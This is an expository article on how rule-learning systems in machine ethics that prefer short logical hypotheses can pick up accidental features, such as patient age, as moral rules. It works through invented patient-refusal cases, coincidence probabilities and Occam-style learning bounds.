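# Accidental correlations learned as moral rules by systems that prefer short hypotheses

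## What does a learner that prefers short moral rules do?

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to enable software to choose the ethically better action. One method is to learn moral rules from examples. Ethicists describe a few dilemmas and state the right answer to each, and a program then searches for a short logical rule that reproduces all of the answers. Because there are few examples, a morally irrelevant feature may happen to correlate with the answers. The program can then return a rule about that feature, which fits every example but may give the wrong answer in a new case.

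*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on one type of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a doctor recommended, and the doctor must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. To provide the program's input, an ethicist scores each action on three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy), from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction, and then states which action is right.

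If a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, for example, accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy and trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1. The difference of 3 is the *duty differential* for autonomy, which measures how much better one action satisfies a duty than the other. The differentials for the other two duties are both −4, but the right answer is to accept the refusal. After four judged cases of this kind, MedEthEx returns a definition of the relation `supersedes(Action1, Action2)`, which holds when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. A doctor can use the definition to get advice about cases that no ethicist has judged.

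### Duties that can give way

The idea of scoring actions on several duties comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. He used the term *prima facie* duty for an obligation that a person should try to satisfy but that a stronger duty can override. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people justly, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. He allowed that others might alter the list. When duties conflict, he told people only to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that a person could then justify almost anything by declaring the convenient duty the strongest.

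Their remedy is to collect conflicts on which ethicists already agree and have a program extract the order of precedence from them. They revise the result if it clashes with ethicists' intuitions about further cases. They take this back-and-forth between cases and principles from John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. For medicine, they started from the four principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which are beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice and respect for autonomy. They left justice out of this dilemma.

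### How inductive logic programming works

MedEthEx finds its definition by inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules which, together with given background knowledge, reproduce the labels of examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce it with a toy problem about who is happy. Alice is happy, while Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living and the other two are estate agents; Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Alice is the one positive example here, the three unhappy people are the negative examples, and the facts about jobs and tastes form the background knowledge. An ILP system could induce this rule:

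`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The rule means that any person is happy if they are a Lego builder and enjoy Lego. The conclusion comes first, the symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". Each elementary statement is called a *literal*, so this rule has three.

The set of rules that a learner proposes is its *hypothesis*. A hypothesis is *complete* when it covers every positive example and *consistent* when it covers no negative one. The Lego rule is both complete and consistent. Without `enjoys_lego(A)` it would cover Bob, and without `lego_builder(A)` it would cover Claire, who are both negative examples. In MedEthEx, each judged case provides one positive and one negative example. In the antibiotic case, "accepting supersedes trying again" is true, and the same statement with the actions swapped is false.

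Someone has to decide beforehand which features a rule may mention. These features make up the *case vocabulary*. ILP researchers use the term "language bias" for the formal specification of what rules may contain. The language bias determines the *hypothesis space*, the set of all hypotheses the learner could return. The learner cannot learn a rule that the bias excludes, however well the rule would fit the examples. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) gives a very small example. With one possible conclusion (something flies), two possible conditions (it is winged, it is a penguin) and a single variable, the ILP system ILASP generates ten candidate rules. Any subset of those ten is a hypothesis, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, counting the empty one.

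Machine ethicists chose inductive logic programming (ILP) because it offers some help with two problems in their field. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, name the scarcity of examples as one of the field's main challenges and call comprehensible output indispensable. Cropper and Dumančić note that ILP systems can often learn from a single example, while many statistical methods need a large number, and a person can read the resulting rules.

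Anderson and Anderson (2014) make a similar case for their later system, GenEth, which helps ethicists derive principles in any domain they choose. Each part of a GenEth principle traces back to the cases it was derived from, so a machine that acts on the principle can cite those cases as precedents. Anderson and Anderson considered support vector machines, a statistical method, but judged that the resulting models had almost no explanatory power. They also wanted rules that could express more than a weighted sum of duties, because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact.

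### Three meanings of "minimal"

A few examples usually leave many hypotheses both complete and consistent, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. It chooses using a score called the *cost function*. Among the rules that fit the cases, a *minimal-hypothesis learner* prefers the one with the fewest literals or the fewest constrained features. Systems described as "minimal" still differ in some meaningful ways.

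Its plainest meaning is the fewest literals. Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, describe how the ILP system Popper achieves this. Popper generates hypotheses in order of increasing size and tests each one against the examples. It keeps those that cover at least one positive example and no negative ones, and looks for the smallest combination of them that covers all the positives. When the search ends, no smaller complete and consistent hypothesis exists in the space. ILASP also looks for the program with the fewest literals, and Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, ground the preference in Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest solution. (Hocquette and Cropper found that smaller hypotheses do not always predict better.)

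The preference for short hypotheses is also a setting that someone chooses. FastLAS, a faster relative of ILASP, lets the user define the cost function. D'Asaro explains that the usual setting adds one point per literal, so the best hypothesis is the shortest. If the user omits this setting, every hypothesis that fits the examples has a cost of zero, and the search does not favour short ones.

Under *minimum description length* (MDL), the cost function adds the size of the rule to the cost of listing its exceptions. Several encodings are possible. Hocquette and Cropper use a simple one:

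cost = false positives + false negatives + number of literals

Under this formula, a five-literal rule that fits every example scores 5. A three-literal rule that gets one example wrong scores 4, so the learner prefers it. Very small sets of examples can produce odd results. With only two positive examples, an empty hypothesis gets both wrong and scores 2, which beats the 3 scored by a three-literal rule that fits both. An MDL learner may therefore misclassify a case that the ethicists judged correctly, whereas standard Popper must fit every example.

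MedEthEx and GenEth count something else again, namely how many duties a rule constrains. A principle in these systems consists of one or more *disjuncts*, which are alternative sets of conditions, and satisfying any one disjunct is enough. For MedEthEx each disjunct has the form

Δnonmaleficence ≥ *a* and Δbeneficence ≥ *b* and Δautonomy ≥ *c*

where Δ marks a duty differential and *a*, *b* and *c* are whole numbers that the learner sets. The lowest possible differential is −4, so a bound of −4 excludes nothing and the duty in question drops out of the disjunct. Anderson and colleagues describe the learned principle as the least specific one that the cases require, and they acknowledge a "bias toward constraining the fewest number of duty differentials". GenEth has a similar aim: it starts from a principle that covers every case, positive and negative, and tightens the bounds until the negative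 cases fall outside. On their published descriptions, neither system compares all possible principles to find the smallest. Minimality is a tendency of the method here, and Popper's guarantee does not carry over.

A learner that prefers general rules and a learner that prefers short ones will often drop the same conditions. Cropper and Dumančić call one hypothesis more general than another if it covers at least as many examples. Deleting a condition from a single rule makes the rule shorter, and the shorter rule covers everything the original did and possibly more. Both learners therefore tend to keep a condition only if it excludes some negative example, so they are liable to drop a morally important condition that happens to exclude none.

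A preference for short principles and a preference for general ones can still favor different principles. Lowering a bound on a duty differential from 3 to 1 makes a principle more general without changing its length, while adding a disjunct makes it more general but longer.

The shortest hypothesis may barely generalise at all, as Law and colleagues show with three coins. Someone flips the coins once and gets heads, tails, heads. The shortest program that explains this result is a list of three facts recording how each coin landed, with a length of three literals. A program with general rules, on which any coin lands heads if it does not land tails and tails if it does not land heads, has six literals. ILASP returns the general program only after a second round of flips comes out differently, because the list of facts cannot explain both rounds.

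### Accidental features

An *accidental feature* is a feature that separates the judged cases but is not a reason for the verdicts. Take an invented set of four patients who refuse treatment. Two of them understand their condition well, and the ethicists judge that the doctor should accept their refusals. The other two have misunderstood it, and the ethicists judge that the doctor should try again. Suppose that both of the well-informed patients also happen to be over sixty and that both of the others are younger. Then these two rules fit the verdicts equally well:

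`accept(P) :- informed(P).`

`accept(P) :- over_sixty(P).`

Both rules are complete and consistent, and each has two literals. The ethicists did not use age in their reasoning, but none of the examples counts against the rule about age.

A learner can return that rule only if its case vocabulary can express it. MedEthEx describes actions only by their scores on three duties, so it cannot state a rule about age. Limiting the vocabulary to moral considerations does not fully remove the problem, however. In a particular set of cases, the level of a genuine duty may happen to rise and fall with the verdicts even though the ethicists decided on other grounds.

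Rules learned by ILP can reflect coincidence, although some advocates have suggested that logical rules are less exposed to it than statistical models are. Dyoub and colleagues observe that standard machine learning finds correlations without revealing why they hold, and they write that the premises of a rule produced by ILP cause its conclusion. The causal claim seems too strong. The premises imply the conclusion within the program, but the learner selected them because they matched the labels on the examples, and that match is itself a correlation. In the second rule above, `over_sixty(P)` implies `accept(P)`, but nobody would call a patient's age the cause of the ethicists' verdict.

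Accidental features are a different problem from mislabelled cases, which ILP researchers call noise. The usual treatment for noise is to let the learner ignore some examples and take a penalty for each. In ILASP the user can attach a penalty to each example, and the system minimises the length of the program plus the penalties for the examples it leaves uncovered. D'Asaro demonstrates this in FastLAS with two contradictory examples, one that the learner must cover and one with a penalty of 1. FastLAS covers the first and leaves the second uncovered, for a total score of 2, with one point for a one-literal rule and one for the uncovered example. This treatment does not help with an accidental feature. All four verdicts about the invented patients are correct and the rule about age fits all four, so no penalty applies and no example looks suspicious.

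Disagreement among judges is also a different problem. Anderson and colleagues admit only dilemmas on which ethicists have reached a consensus, and they say their system can learn a principle only to the extent that the experts agree. GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is mistaken or the cases are described too coarsely. In the second case, the ethicist has to add a feature or widen the range of degrees. The four patients would not trigger this check. A panel of ethicists could agree on every verdict, each time for the right reason, and the learner would still receive only the features and the verdicts, without the reasons that connect them.

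## Why can a coincidence beat the morally relevant feature?

In the invented set of four patients, the rule about age was exactly as long as the rule about understanding. An accidental rule can also be shorter than the rule the ethicists had in mind, in which case a learner that minimises literals will return the accidental one. The danger is greatest when the right verdict depends on several conditions together, because each condition adds a literal to the intended rule.

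*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), a review of logic-based work in machine ethics, accepts Ross's view that a theory with only one principle must fail. If that is right, a correct moral rule will often need two or more conditions, while a rule based on an irrelevant feature that happens to match the verdicts needs only one.

### Six invented patients

In this constructed example, six competent adults refuse a treatment. The ethicists accept a refusal if the patient understands the treatment and decides without pressure from relatives or anyone else. They challenge any other refusal, meaning the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind.

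| Age | Informed | Voluntary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | yes | yes | accept |
| 68 | yes | yes | accept |
| 80 | yes | yes | accept |
| 34 | yes | no | challenge |
| 45 | no | yes | challenge |
| 29 | no | no | challenge |

The ethicists' own standard, the *intended rule*, has three literals:

`accept(P) :- informed(P), voluntary(P).`

If the case vocabulary also includes whether a patient is over 65, a rule with two literals fits the same six verdicts:

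`accept(P) :- over_65(P).`

Popper, which tries hypotheses in order of size, would return the age rule. It starts with the one-literal hypothesis `accept(P)`, which accepts every refusal, so it covers the three patients whom the ethicists challenged. At two literals it has three candidates. `informed` alone covers the 34-year-old and `voluntary` alone covers the 45-year-old, so both are inconsistent. `over_65` covers exactly the three accepted patients. Once Popper has a complete and consistent hypothesis, it looks only for shorter ones, as the pseudocode in Hocquette and Cropper shows. None exist here, so the search ends before Popper tests the intended rule.

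A doctor who followed the age rule would wrongly accept the refusal of a 90-year-old who has misunderstood the treatment and wrongly challenge a well-informed 40-year-old who is under no pressure.

A preference for short hypotheses keeps some coincidences out. In the coin example from Law and colleagues, the first coin landed heads in both rounds, but the general program that ILASP returned allows it to land tails. A rule that this coin always lands heads would have needed a seventh literal, which the examples did not require. ILASP added that literal only after the user supplied a negative example ruling out tails for that coin. A coincidence therefore gets into the shortest hypothesis when it replaces something longer, as `over_65` replaces two conditions in the patient example.

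### What one contrast case changes

If we add a seventh patient, a 74-year-old who refuses freely but has misunderstood the treatment, the ethicists challenge the refusal. The age rule covers this patient, so it is no longer consistent, and no other two-literal rule in this vocabulary fits all seven cases. The learner has to try three-literal rules, where it can find the intended one.

D'Asaro uses a FastLAS run about birds to show that one example can change the learned rule. In the examples, Polly flies and Tweety, a penguin, does not. FastLAS returns the rule that a bird flies if it is not a penguin. Without the Tweety example, it returns the shorter rule that all birds fly.

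The 74-year-old does not get rid of age completely, however. This rule also has three literals and fits all seven cases:

`accept(P) :- over_65(P), informed(P).`

All three accepted patients are informed and over 65, and none of the four challenged patients is both. The contrast case shows that being over 65 is not enough for the ethicists to accept a refusal, but it could still be necessary. An informed 30-year-old under no pressure, whose refusal the ethicists accepted, would have ruled out both age rules, because neither covers that patient.

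This reasoning assumes that the learner must fit every case. Under the simple MDL formula, the two-literal age rule would score 3 on the seven cases (two literals plus one error), so it would only tie with the intended rule.

### Three routes to the wrong rule

A learner can miss the intended rule for three reasons: the rule is longer than an accidental one, the two are equally long and the learner picks the accidental one, or the learner's vocabulary lacks a feature that the intended rule needs.

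A rule's length depends partly on the available vocabulary, so it can change even when the patients and verdicts stay the same. The age rule has only two literals because `over_65` was supplied as a feature. If the cases gave each patient's age as a number, the rule might instead read `accept(P) :- age(P,A), A >= 68.` This has three literals if the comparison counts as one, so it would tie with the intended rule. Conversely, the background knowledge could define an `autonomous` patient as one who is informed and acts voluntarily. The intended rule would then need only two literals and would tie with the `over_65` rule.

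A person doesn't have to choose the cut-off either. D'Asaro gave FastLAS four cars. The two at speeds of 60 and 80 were acceptable, and the two at 30 and 110 were not. FastLAS returned a rule with a lower bound of 60 and an upper bound of 80, although D'Asaro had specified neither bound. If it treated the six patients the same way, it would set a lower bound of 68, the age of the youngest patient whose refusal the ethicists accepted.

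Ties can arise between two accidental rules as well as between an accidental rule and the intended one. Suppose that each of the six dilemmas lists two options, "accept" and "challenge", and that whoever wrote them always put the right answer first. This is again a constructed example. The following rule then fits all six verdicts:

`accept(P) :- accept_listed_first(P).`

This rule has two literals, the same as the age rule. Both are shorter than the intended rule, and the cost function does not favor either. Hocquette and Cropper note that several hypotheses can share the lowest cost, so two systems guaranteed to find an optimal hypothesis may return different ones.

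When two features fit the examples equally well, the system's choice between them depends on details that have nothing to do with ethics. In one of D'Asaro's tasks, features *a* and *b* are both present in the positive case and both absent from the negative one. FastLAS returns the rule about *a*, but when D'Asaro sets a penalty of 10 points for using *a* and 1 point for using *b*, it returns the rule about *b*.

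Another of D'Asaro's tasks is closer to a moral or legal rule because it concerns who may have access to something. The log contains one granted request, from a manager with high clearance, and one denied request, from a staff member with low clearance. "Grant access to managers" and "grant access to people with high clearance" both have a length of 2. By default, FastLAS returns the rule about managers. When D'Asaro adds a one-point penalty for conditions about a person's role, it returns the rule about clearance from the same log. An organisation that cared only about clearance would have received the wrong policy from the default setting, with no warning that an equally short alternative existed.

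The remaining cause is a missing feature, without which the system cannot express the intended rule. If no permitted hypothesis fits the examples, FastLAS reports that the task has no solution. Suppose the vocabulary for the six patients contained `informed` but neither `voluntary` nor `over_65`. The 34-year-old would then have the same description as the three accepted patients but the opposite verdict. FastLAS would report failure, and GenEth's check for contradictions would flag the same conflict. Either result would prompt the ethicists to ask what they had left out.

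If the vocabulary includes `over_65`, the 34-year-old differs from the accepted patients, so the cases no longer contradict each other and the learner returns the age rule without a warning. The accidental feature hides the gap in the vocabulary. More cases may eventually reveal the gap, but no preference among the available rules can fix it, because the intended rule is not one of them.

### How likely is a coincidence?

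How often an irrelevant feature fits the verdicts by chance depends on the number of cases and the number of features. Suppose there are *m* judged cases and *k* irrelevant yes/no features, each equally likely to be true or false in any case and independent of the verdicts and the other features.

A single feature matches the verdict in one case with probability 1/2, so it matches all *m* verdicts with probability 2^(−m). It is equally useful to the learner if it is the opposite of the verdict every time, because a rule can contain the negated feature. The probability that it separates the cases in one direction or the other is therefore 2 × 2^(−m), or 2^(1−m). The probability that all *k* features fail to do so is (1 − 2^(1−m))^k, which gives:

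P(at least one feature separates the cases) = 1 − (1 − 2^(1−m))^k

| Irrelevant features | 4 cases | 6 cases | 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 74% | 27% | 2% |
| 50 | over 99% | 80% | 9% |

Each additional case halves the probability that a single irrelevant feature fits all the cases by coincidence. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the probability that at least one of them does, as long as that probability is small, so one extra case roughly offsets the doubling. The figures for four cases do not apply to MedEthEx, because its vocabulary consists of graded duties rather than irrelevant yes/no features.

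Jensen and Cohen (2000) analyse the general problem behind these numbers in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*. A learning algorithm compares many candidates and selects the one with the best score. With many candidates, the best score is likely to be high even if every candidate is worthless, just as somebody in a large crowd will probably guess six coin tosses correctly. Jensen and Cohen trace three familiar faults to a failure to allow for this: choosing the wrong features, fitting the training data too closely, and getting worse results from a longer search. A perfect fit to six verdicts is therefore much weaker evidence for a feature the learner picked out of fifty than for one that someone had named in advance.

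The formula allows every feature to appear negated. This suits ILASP, which generates negated conditions automatically, but in FastLAS the user has to declare them. If the ten features can appear only in positive form, the probability for six cases falls from 27% to about 15%. Irrelevant features may also overlap, as being over 65 and being retired do, and ten overlapping features give fewer independent chances of a match than ten separate ones.

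Unequal numbers of each verdict can raise the risk of a coincidental match, because an uncommon trait is more likely to line up with an uncommon verdict. If the ethicists accept five refusals and challenge one, a feature that is true of five patients in six on average will separate the cases about 7% of the time, compared with 3% for a feature true of half the patients.

Numerical features are even more dangerous, because the learner can choose the cut-off after the verdicts are known. Suppose all six patients have different ages and age has nothing to do with the verdicts. The three accepted patients can appear in the age ranking in 20 equally likely ways. In two of these, they are the three oldest or the three youngest, so a single cut-off separates them from the others 10% of the time. If the learner can set both a lower and an upper bound, as FastLAS did for the cars, the accepted patients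 only need to be next to each other in the ranking, which happens in four of the 20 arrangements, or 20% of the time.

### Rules with more than one condition

The discussion so far concerns single accidental features, but most learners can also combine features, which quickly increases the number of candidate rules. Ten yes/no features give 20 conditions if each can be negated. A learner can combine these conditions into 180 consistent pairs and 960 consistent triples.

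A given pair of irrelevant conditions is less likely to fit than a single condition, but there are far more pairs. With six cases, three accepted and three challenged, the probability that some rule with at most two irrelevant conditions fits all the verdicts is about 50%, compared with 27% for single conditions alone. With ten cases, five of each kind, the probability for rules with at most two conditions is at most about 6%. A rule with two conditions has three literals, so in the patient example it can only match the intended rule in length. It would be shorter, and therefore preferred, if the ethicists' standard had three conditions.

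A rule that mixes relevant and irrelevant conditions is even easier to find. In the six-patient example, `informed` already excludes the 45-year-old and the 29-year-old, so an irrelevant feature that replaces `voluntary` only has to be true of the three accepted patients and false of the 34-year-old. Matching four verdicts instead of six raises the probability from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. With ten irrelevant features, the probability that at least one can replace `voluntary` is 74%, and the probability that at least one can replace either `voluntary` or `informed` is about 87%. Each such rule has three literals, the same number as the intended rule.

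These mixed rules would be hard for an ethicist to dismiss at a glance, since half of each rule is correct. A learner can recover part of the ethicists' reasoning and fill in the rest by coincidence, as happened with the rule `over_65(P), informed(P)`, which the case of the 74-year-old did not rule out.

Some experimental evidence supports the concern about large numbers of candidates. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that searching more extensively for rules lowered predictive accuracy in many of the real-world domains they tested. They considered this especially relevant to methods that discard candidates only when it is safe, and therefore reach the same answer as an exhaustive search. Popper's search is one such method. Hocquette and Cropper also cite work by Zahálka and Železný, who linked overfitting to the number of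 hypotheses a learner tests rather than the complexity of the hypothesis it returns. None of this work concerned moral verdicts, and a wider search does not always do harm. But the findings suggest that a short rule deserves less confidence if the learner had very many short rules to choose from.

### Correlations that more cases preserve

The calculations above treat irrelevant features as independent of the verdicts. If they are, more cases quickly remove coincidences. But a correlation can also come from how someone wrote or selected the cases, and then more cases of the same kind will preserve it. If a writer always lists the right answer first, the option-order rule will fit a thousand dilemmas as well as it fits six.

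Psychologists have found built-in correlations in well-known moral dilemmas. In a sacrificial dilemma, such as the trolley problem, a person can endorse harming one individual for the greater good. Crone and Laham (2017), in *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences?*, point out that in the standard versions, giving the utilitarian answer always means endorsing an action. Someone who gives that answer may be a utilitarian or just prefer acting to doing nothing.

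Crone and Laham studied human participants, but the same ambiguity would affect a rule learner. If a utilitarian judged a hundred standard dilemmas, "choose the option that involves acting" would reproduce all hundred verdicts, and so would "choose the option that saves more people". The two rules give different verdicts when doing nothing would save more people, but the standard set contains no such case.

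In *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*, Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2011) raise a similar objection to earlier brain-imaging studies. Those studies compared utilitarian judgments with deontological (duty-based) ones but did not control for whether a judgment was intuitive. In the dilemmas they used, the deontological answer was usually also the intuitive one, so a difference in brain activity could reflect either property. Repeating the experiment with the same dilemmas would not show which.

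Correlations can also arise when nobody writes the cases. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-based system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, they would have been in much greater danger.

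Caruana and colleagues later trained a different kind of model on records of 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets, and it learned the same pattern. More records from hospitals with the same practice would only have strengthened that pattern. The model also associated the absence of a particular blood test result with lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order that test for patients who look healthy. These were predictions about risk, not moral verdicts, and a preference for short rules did not cause the error. But they show that having many cases does not prevent such errors when the people who produced the data also produced the correlation.

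Many built-in correlations are imperfect. TruthfulQA tests whether language models answer questions truthfully. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the questions. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, explains part of the reason. They had written many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another because they originally needed to recognise the same answer in different words. When people later displayed all the options together, a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The wording of the answers also provides clues. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

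A learner that must fit every example could not use the negation clue on the whole benchmark, since a rule based on it would miss three quarters of the true answers. But in a small set of cases, an imperfect clue can match every verdict. Suppose a writer's habits make some feature match the verdict 90% of the time. The probability that it matches every verdict is 0.9^6, or 53%, in a set of six cases, 35% in a set of ten, and still 12% in a set of twenty. For a balanced feature with no connection to the verdicts, the probability is 1.6% for six cases and 0.1% for ten. A few extra cases will therefore usually rule out a feature that matches by pure chance, but they are much less likely to rule out one that matches because of a writer's habits.

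The six patients' ages could match the verdicts by chance or because of how the ethicist pictures patients. If the ethicist assigned ages at random, a few more patients would probably break the pattern. But if the ethicist always pictures a thoughtful person refusing treatment as elderly, and a confused or pressured one as young, the age rule would still fit every verdict with two literals after fifty more patients.

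## Is a shorter rule more likely to be right?

The learner preferred the age rule to the ethicists' standard because the age rule was one literal shorter. That preference makes sense only if short rules tend to be right more often than long ones, and a well-known mathematical result seems to support this. In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved that a program can learn reliably if it has a fast way of finding a fairly short hypothesis that fits all its examples. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain that Blumer and colleagues did not require the shortest hypothesis because, for some kinds of rule, no fast way of finding it is known or expected.

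"Reliably" here means that the learner will probably return a rule that is approximately correct, a technical definition that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The rule may still make some mistakes in new cases, and there is a small chance that it makes many.

### The Occam bound

In its simplest form, the result gives the number of judged cases a learner needs:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

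Here *m* is the number of cases, |H| is the number of hypotheses in the space, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the highest error rate they will tolerate in new cases, and δ, the risk they will accept of getting a rule worse than that. If *m* is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the space that fits all *m* cases has an error rate of at most ε.

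A rule with an error rate above ε gets one random case right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets *m* independent cases right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The space contains at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all *m* cases is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

With ten yes/no features, a learner that can negate each one has 20 possible rules with a single condition. If the user will tolerate an error rate of 10% (ε = 0.1) and a 5% risk of exceeding it (δ = 0.05), the bound is (ln 20 + ln(1/0.05))/0.1, or about 60 cases.

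If the learner may also combine two conditions, there are 200 rules and it needs 83 cases. With up to three conditions, there are 1,160 rules and it needs 101. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a learner can consider many more rules with modestly more cases. Greater accuracy requires a larger increase, since halving the tolerated error rate to 5% doubles the original 60 cases to 120.

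The best argument for preferring short rules is that there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit a long series of cases by luck. But six cases are too few for a useful guarantee. With 20 possible rules and a 5% risk that the guarantee fails, the argument shows only that a rule that fits all six cases has an error rate of at most 63%, a limit higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

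*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed to identify the correct rule. Each yes/no verdict provides at most one bit of information, so a learner choosing among |H| rules needs at least log₂|H| examples on average. For the 200 rules with one or two conditions, that is 7.6 examples, so six patients are in general too few to single out one rule, whatever method the learner uses.

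### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only if future cases come from the same source as the cases already judged. In Rivest's version of the framework, examples come at random from a fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not need to know.

After sixty cases from the ethicist who always pictures a thoughtful patient as elderly, the age rule would satisfy the bound. The guarantee would be correct, in that the rule would probably do well on the next case the same ethicist wrote. But the guarantee would not apply in a hospital where thoughtful young patients also refuse treatment.

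Sets of moral dilemmas are rarely random samples. Anderson and colleagues admit only dilemmas on which ethicists agree, so their cases differ systematically from the refusals a doctor meets at work. The bound does not strictly apply to cases selected this way.

Even when the bound does apply, a rule with a low error rate can still be the wrong rule. The bound counts every mistake equally, regardless of who is harmed. If informed patients under 65 made up 8% of refusals, a rule could wrongly challenge all of those refusals and still meet the 10% target.

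Rivest also assumes that the available features can define the concept the learner is looking for. In the patient example, the vocabulary would have to contain both `informed` and `voluntary`. If `voluntary` is missing, the bound can still certify a rule that fits enough cases, but only as a good substitute for the ethicists' standard on cases from the same source.

### Few rules or short rules?

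The bound depends on how many rules the learner could have returned, not on their length. Statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a deliberately absurd example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number has the form p^(p^p), where *p* is a prime no larger than the number of cases. The first is number 16 and the second is 7,625,597,484,987. Most of the later ones must be extremely long and complicated.

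With 60 cases, this procedure allows only 17 rules, because there are 17 primes up to 60. If one of them fits every case, it gets a slightly stronger guarantee than a rule that does so from the set of 20 one-condition rules. As Shalizi says, the guarantee comes entirely from restricting the search. The bound favors simple rules because there are few of them, and it would favor any other sufficiently small set in the same way.

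Warmuth, one of Blumer's co-authors, later described the method in similar terms. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, *Some Weak Learning Results*, which he wrote with Helmbold, describes such a learner as one that chooses from a "small" class of hypotheses, without mentioning simplicity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also quote Judea Pearl, whose 1978 analysis Blumer and colleagues built on: "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

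The set of rules must also be fixed before anyone looks at the verdicts. Suppose someone adds `over_65` to the vocabulary only after noticing that the three accepted patients are the oldest. There are then more than 20 candidates, because the count has to include every other feature and cut-off that the person would have added if it had matched.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis think shortness still has a practical use. A small set of rules helps only if it contains the right rule or a close approximation, and the learner does not know in advance what the right rule looks like. Length has a minimum, so the learner can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until the set includes the right rule. Shalizi's list of primes lacks this advantage because there is no reason to expect a good rule to be on it.

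Keinath-Esmail and Louis were replying to Daniel Herrmann, a philosopher who had argued that a learner restricted to the most *complex* rules would do just as well. They reject that comparison on technical grounds, partly because there may be no most complex rule. But they agree with him that the mathematics gives no reason to believe a rule just because it is simple. A learner that prefers short rules predicts no better than one that guesses when the results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases. The preference helps only when the right rules happen to be short in the learner's vocabulary.

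Popper tries shorter rules first, which has the practical advantage that Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe, but it reaches the ethicists' three-literal rule only if the cases have already ruled out every shorter one.

### Simplicity as a virtue and simplicity as evidence

In 1999, computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two claims that people make under the name of Occam's razor. As Hocquette and Cropper summarise them, the first is that if two hypotheses will do equally well on new cases, we should choose the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two hypotheses fit the *training* cases equally well, we should choose the simpler one because it will probably do better on new cases. Hocquette and Cropper report that people widely accept the first claim, but that the second is generally incorrect.

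Choosing the age rule is justified only if a shorter rule is more likely to be right. The age rule and the intended rule fit the six patients equally well but would perform differently in a hospital, so it doesn't matter which is nicer to read.

Researchers began testing the claim about evidence long before they could compute optimal logical rules. Many early experiments used decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features. Murphy and Pazzani (1993), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, studied all the trees that classify every training example correctly, instead of the single tree a standard learner would build. They found that trees slightly larger than the smallest often predicted new cases more accurately. But Hocquette and Cropper also cite a 2007 study by Esmeir and Markovitch that supported the preference for simpler trees.

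### A test of seven cost functions

The most direct evidence about logical rules comes from Hocquette and Cropper's own experiments, published in July 2026. Earlier comparisons used learners that take shortcuts in their search, so either the cost function or the shortcut could have caused a poor result. Hocquette and Cropper extended Popper to support seven cost functions and ran it without a time limit. Each hypothesis it returned was therefore provably the best in its space according to the chosen function.

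The functions differ in how they treat two kinds of error and in whether they count literals. A false negative is a positive example that the hypothesis does not cover, and a false positive is a negative example that it covers. The last column compares the age rule with the intended rule under each function, using the six invented patients.

| Cost function | What it minimises | Age rule or intended rule? |
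|---|---|---|
| Error | all errors | tie |
| ErrorSize | all errors, then literals | age rule |
| FnFp | false negatives, then false positives | tie |
| FnFpSize | false negatives, then false positives, then literals | age rule |
| FpFn | false positives, then false negatives | tie |
| FpFnSize | false positives, then false negatives, then literals | age rule |
| MDL | errors plus literals | age rule |

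All four functions that count literals rank the age rule above the intended rule. The other three give both rules a perfect score, so the choice depends on details of the search. Removing the preference for short rules therefore removes the bias towards the age rule in this example, but it does not make the learner favour the intended rule.

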